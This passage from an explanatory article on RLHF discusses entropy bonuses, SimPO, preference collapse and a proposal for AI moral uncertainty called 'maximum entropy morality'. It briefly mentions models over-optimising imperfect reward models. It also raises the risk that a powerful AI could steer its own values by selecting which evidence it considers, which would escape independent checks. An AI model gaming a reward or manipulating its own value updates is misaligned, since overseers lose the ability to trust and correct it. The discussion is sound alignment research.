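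Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failure to the lack of a restoring force. As a model drifts from its reference, the relative-entropy penalty grows and pulls it back. An entropy bonus instead rewards the model more as it assigns lower probability to its own answers. Penalising entropy prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one, so the direction of the bonus isn't the whole explanation. They describe the evidence for their explanation as correlational, and their experiments used one task and a single run for each setting.

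Çağatan and Akgün also prove that SimPO, a popular method that trains directly on recorded comparisons without a reference model, corresponds to maximising reward plus entropy, with an adjustment for length and a fixed margin required between the preferred and rejected answers. SimPO works well, and they suggest that the fixed margin and the limited set of recorded answers partly substitute for a reference model. Both safeguards are absent when a model generates new answers during training and a reward model scores them.

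*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argues that a reference penalty can cause *preference collapse*, in which the trained model almost stops producing answers that a minority prefers. Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, so that the Bradley–Terry gap is ln 1.5. If the reference model produces both equally often and τ = 0.1, the trained model's odds of producing A rather than B are 1.5 to the tenth power, so it produces A 98 per cent of the time. Setting τ = 1 lowers this to 60 per cent, but only when the reference model is even. If the reference model favours A nine to one, the trained model still produces A 93 per cent of the time.

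The paper's remedy, preference matching, uses an entropy term whose weight makes the policy proportional to exp(r), so the model produces A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. This seems compatible with the finding that entropy bonuses fail, because preference matching assumes that the rewards are right, and over-optimisation occurs because they are wrong. Whether a 60–40 split is desirable also depends on whether it comes from disagreement or carelessness. If people disagree, the split gives the minority some of what they want, but if everybody wants A and some chose B carelessly, the model only repeats their mistakes.

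### Distributions over whole value systems

Maximum entropy morality, proposed in August 2026, extends the inference of reward distributions from one person's preferences to moral values in general. An advanced AI would hold a probability distribution over whole value systems, starting with something like humanity's present moral uncertainty as the reference distribution. New moral evidence, such as an argument or people's reports of suffering, would add constraints, and the AI would choose the distribution that satisfied them with the smallest relative entropy from the old one. The AI would use entropy as part of its rule for changing beliefs and would not value it for its own sake.

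The AI would also have to act within fixed limits, which include keeping major changes reversible, preserving human oversight, recording how each update came about and preventing any single agent from dominating the others. These limits are meant to protect people's ability to keep working out what is good, so that nobody has to settle the question before building the AI.

The author acknowledges serious difficulties with the proposal. It is unclear what counts as moral evidence, and ethical theories disagree about it. A powerful AI could steer its own values by selecting the evidence, so the proposal requires independent checks and a traceable record of sources. Nobody could list all possible value systems, and near-copies of one system could gain influence through their number, as near-duplicate answers do in preference data. A practical AI would have to approximate the whole calculation.

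Value systems also have no common scale. Suppose the AI gives one system a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the first assigns an action +1 and the second assigns it −100, the average is −9.1, so the less probable system determines the result. The author suggests normalising each system's values, but any normalisation requires a judgement about how much each system should count. An expected-margin constraint would require the same judgement, because it also averages numbers across value systems.

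Averaging also ignores risk. The author considers a change with a 51 per cent chance of great good and a 49 per cent chance of great suffering, and proposes maximising the average *logarithm* of value instead. If the present is worth 1 and the change could raise this to 1.9 or lower it to 0.1, the ordinary average is 1.02, which slightly favours the change. The average logarithm is −0.80, compared with 0 for leaving things alone, so the AI would reject the change. But a logarithm requires positive values measured from a meaningful zero, and comparisons between options don't establish a zero or ensure that values are positive.

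The author also hopes that wide moral uncertainty will lead the AI to support many ways of life, but a wide distribution doesn't ensure this. If value systems with a total probability of 0.6 score one way of organising society 1 point above another, and the rest score it 1 point below, an AI that maximises the average score chooses the first everywhere. Only the fixed limits, or a decision rule that gives minorities some protection, would then preserve the second. The author considers a limited number of vetoes for this purpose, since unlimited vetoes could block every decision.
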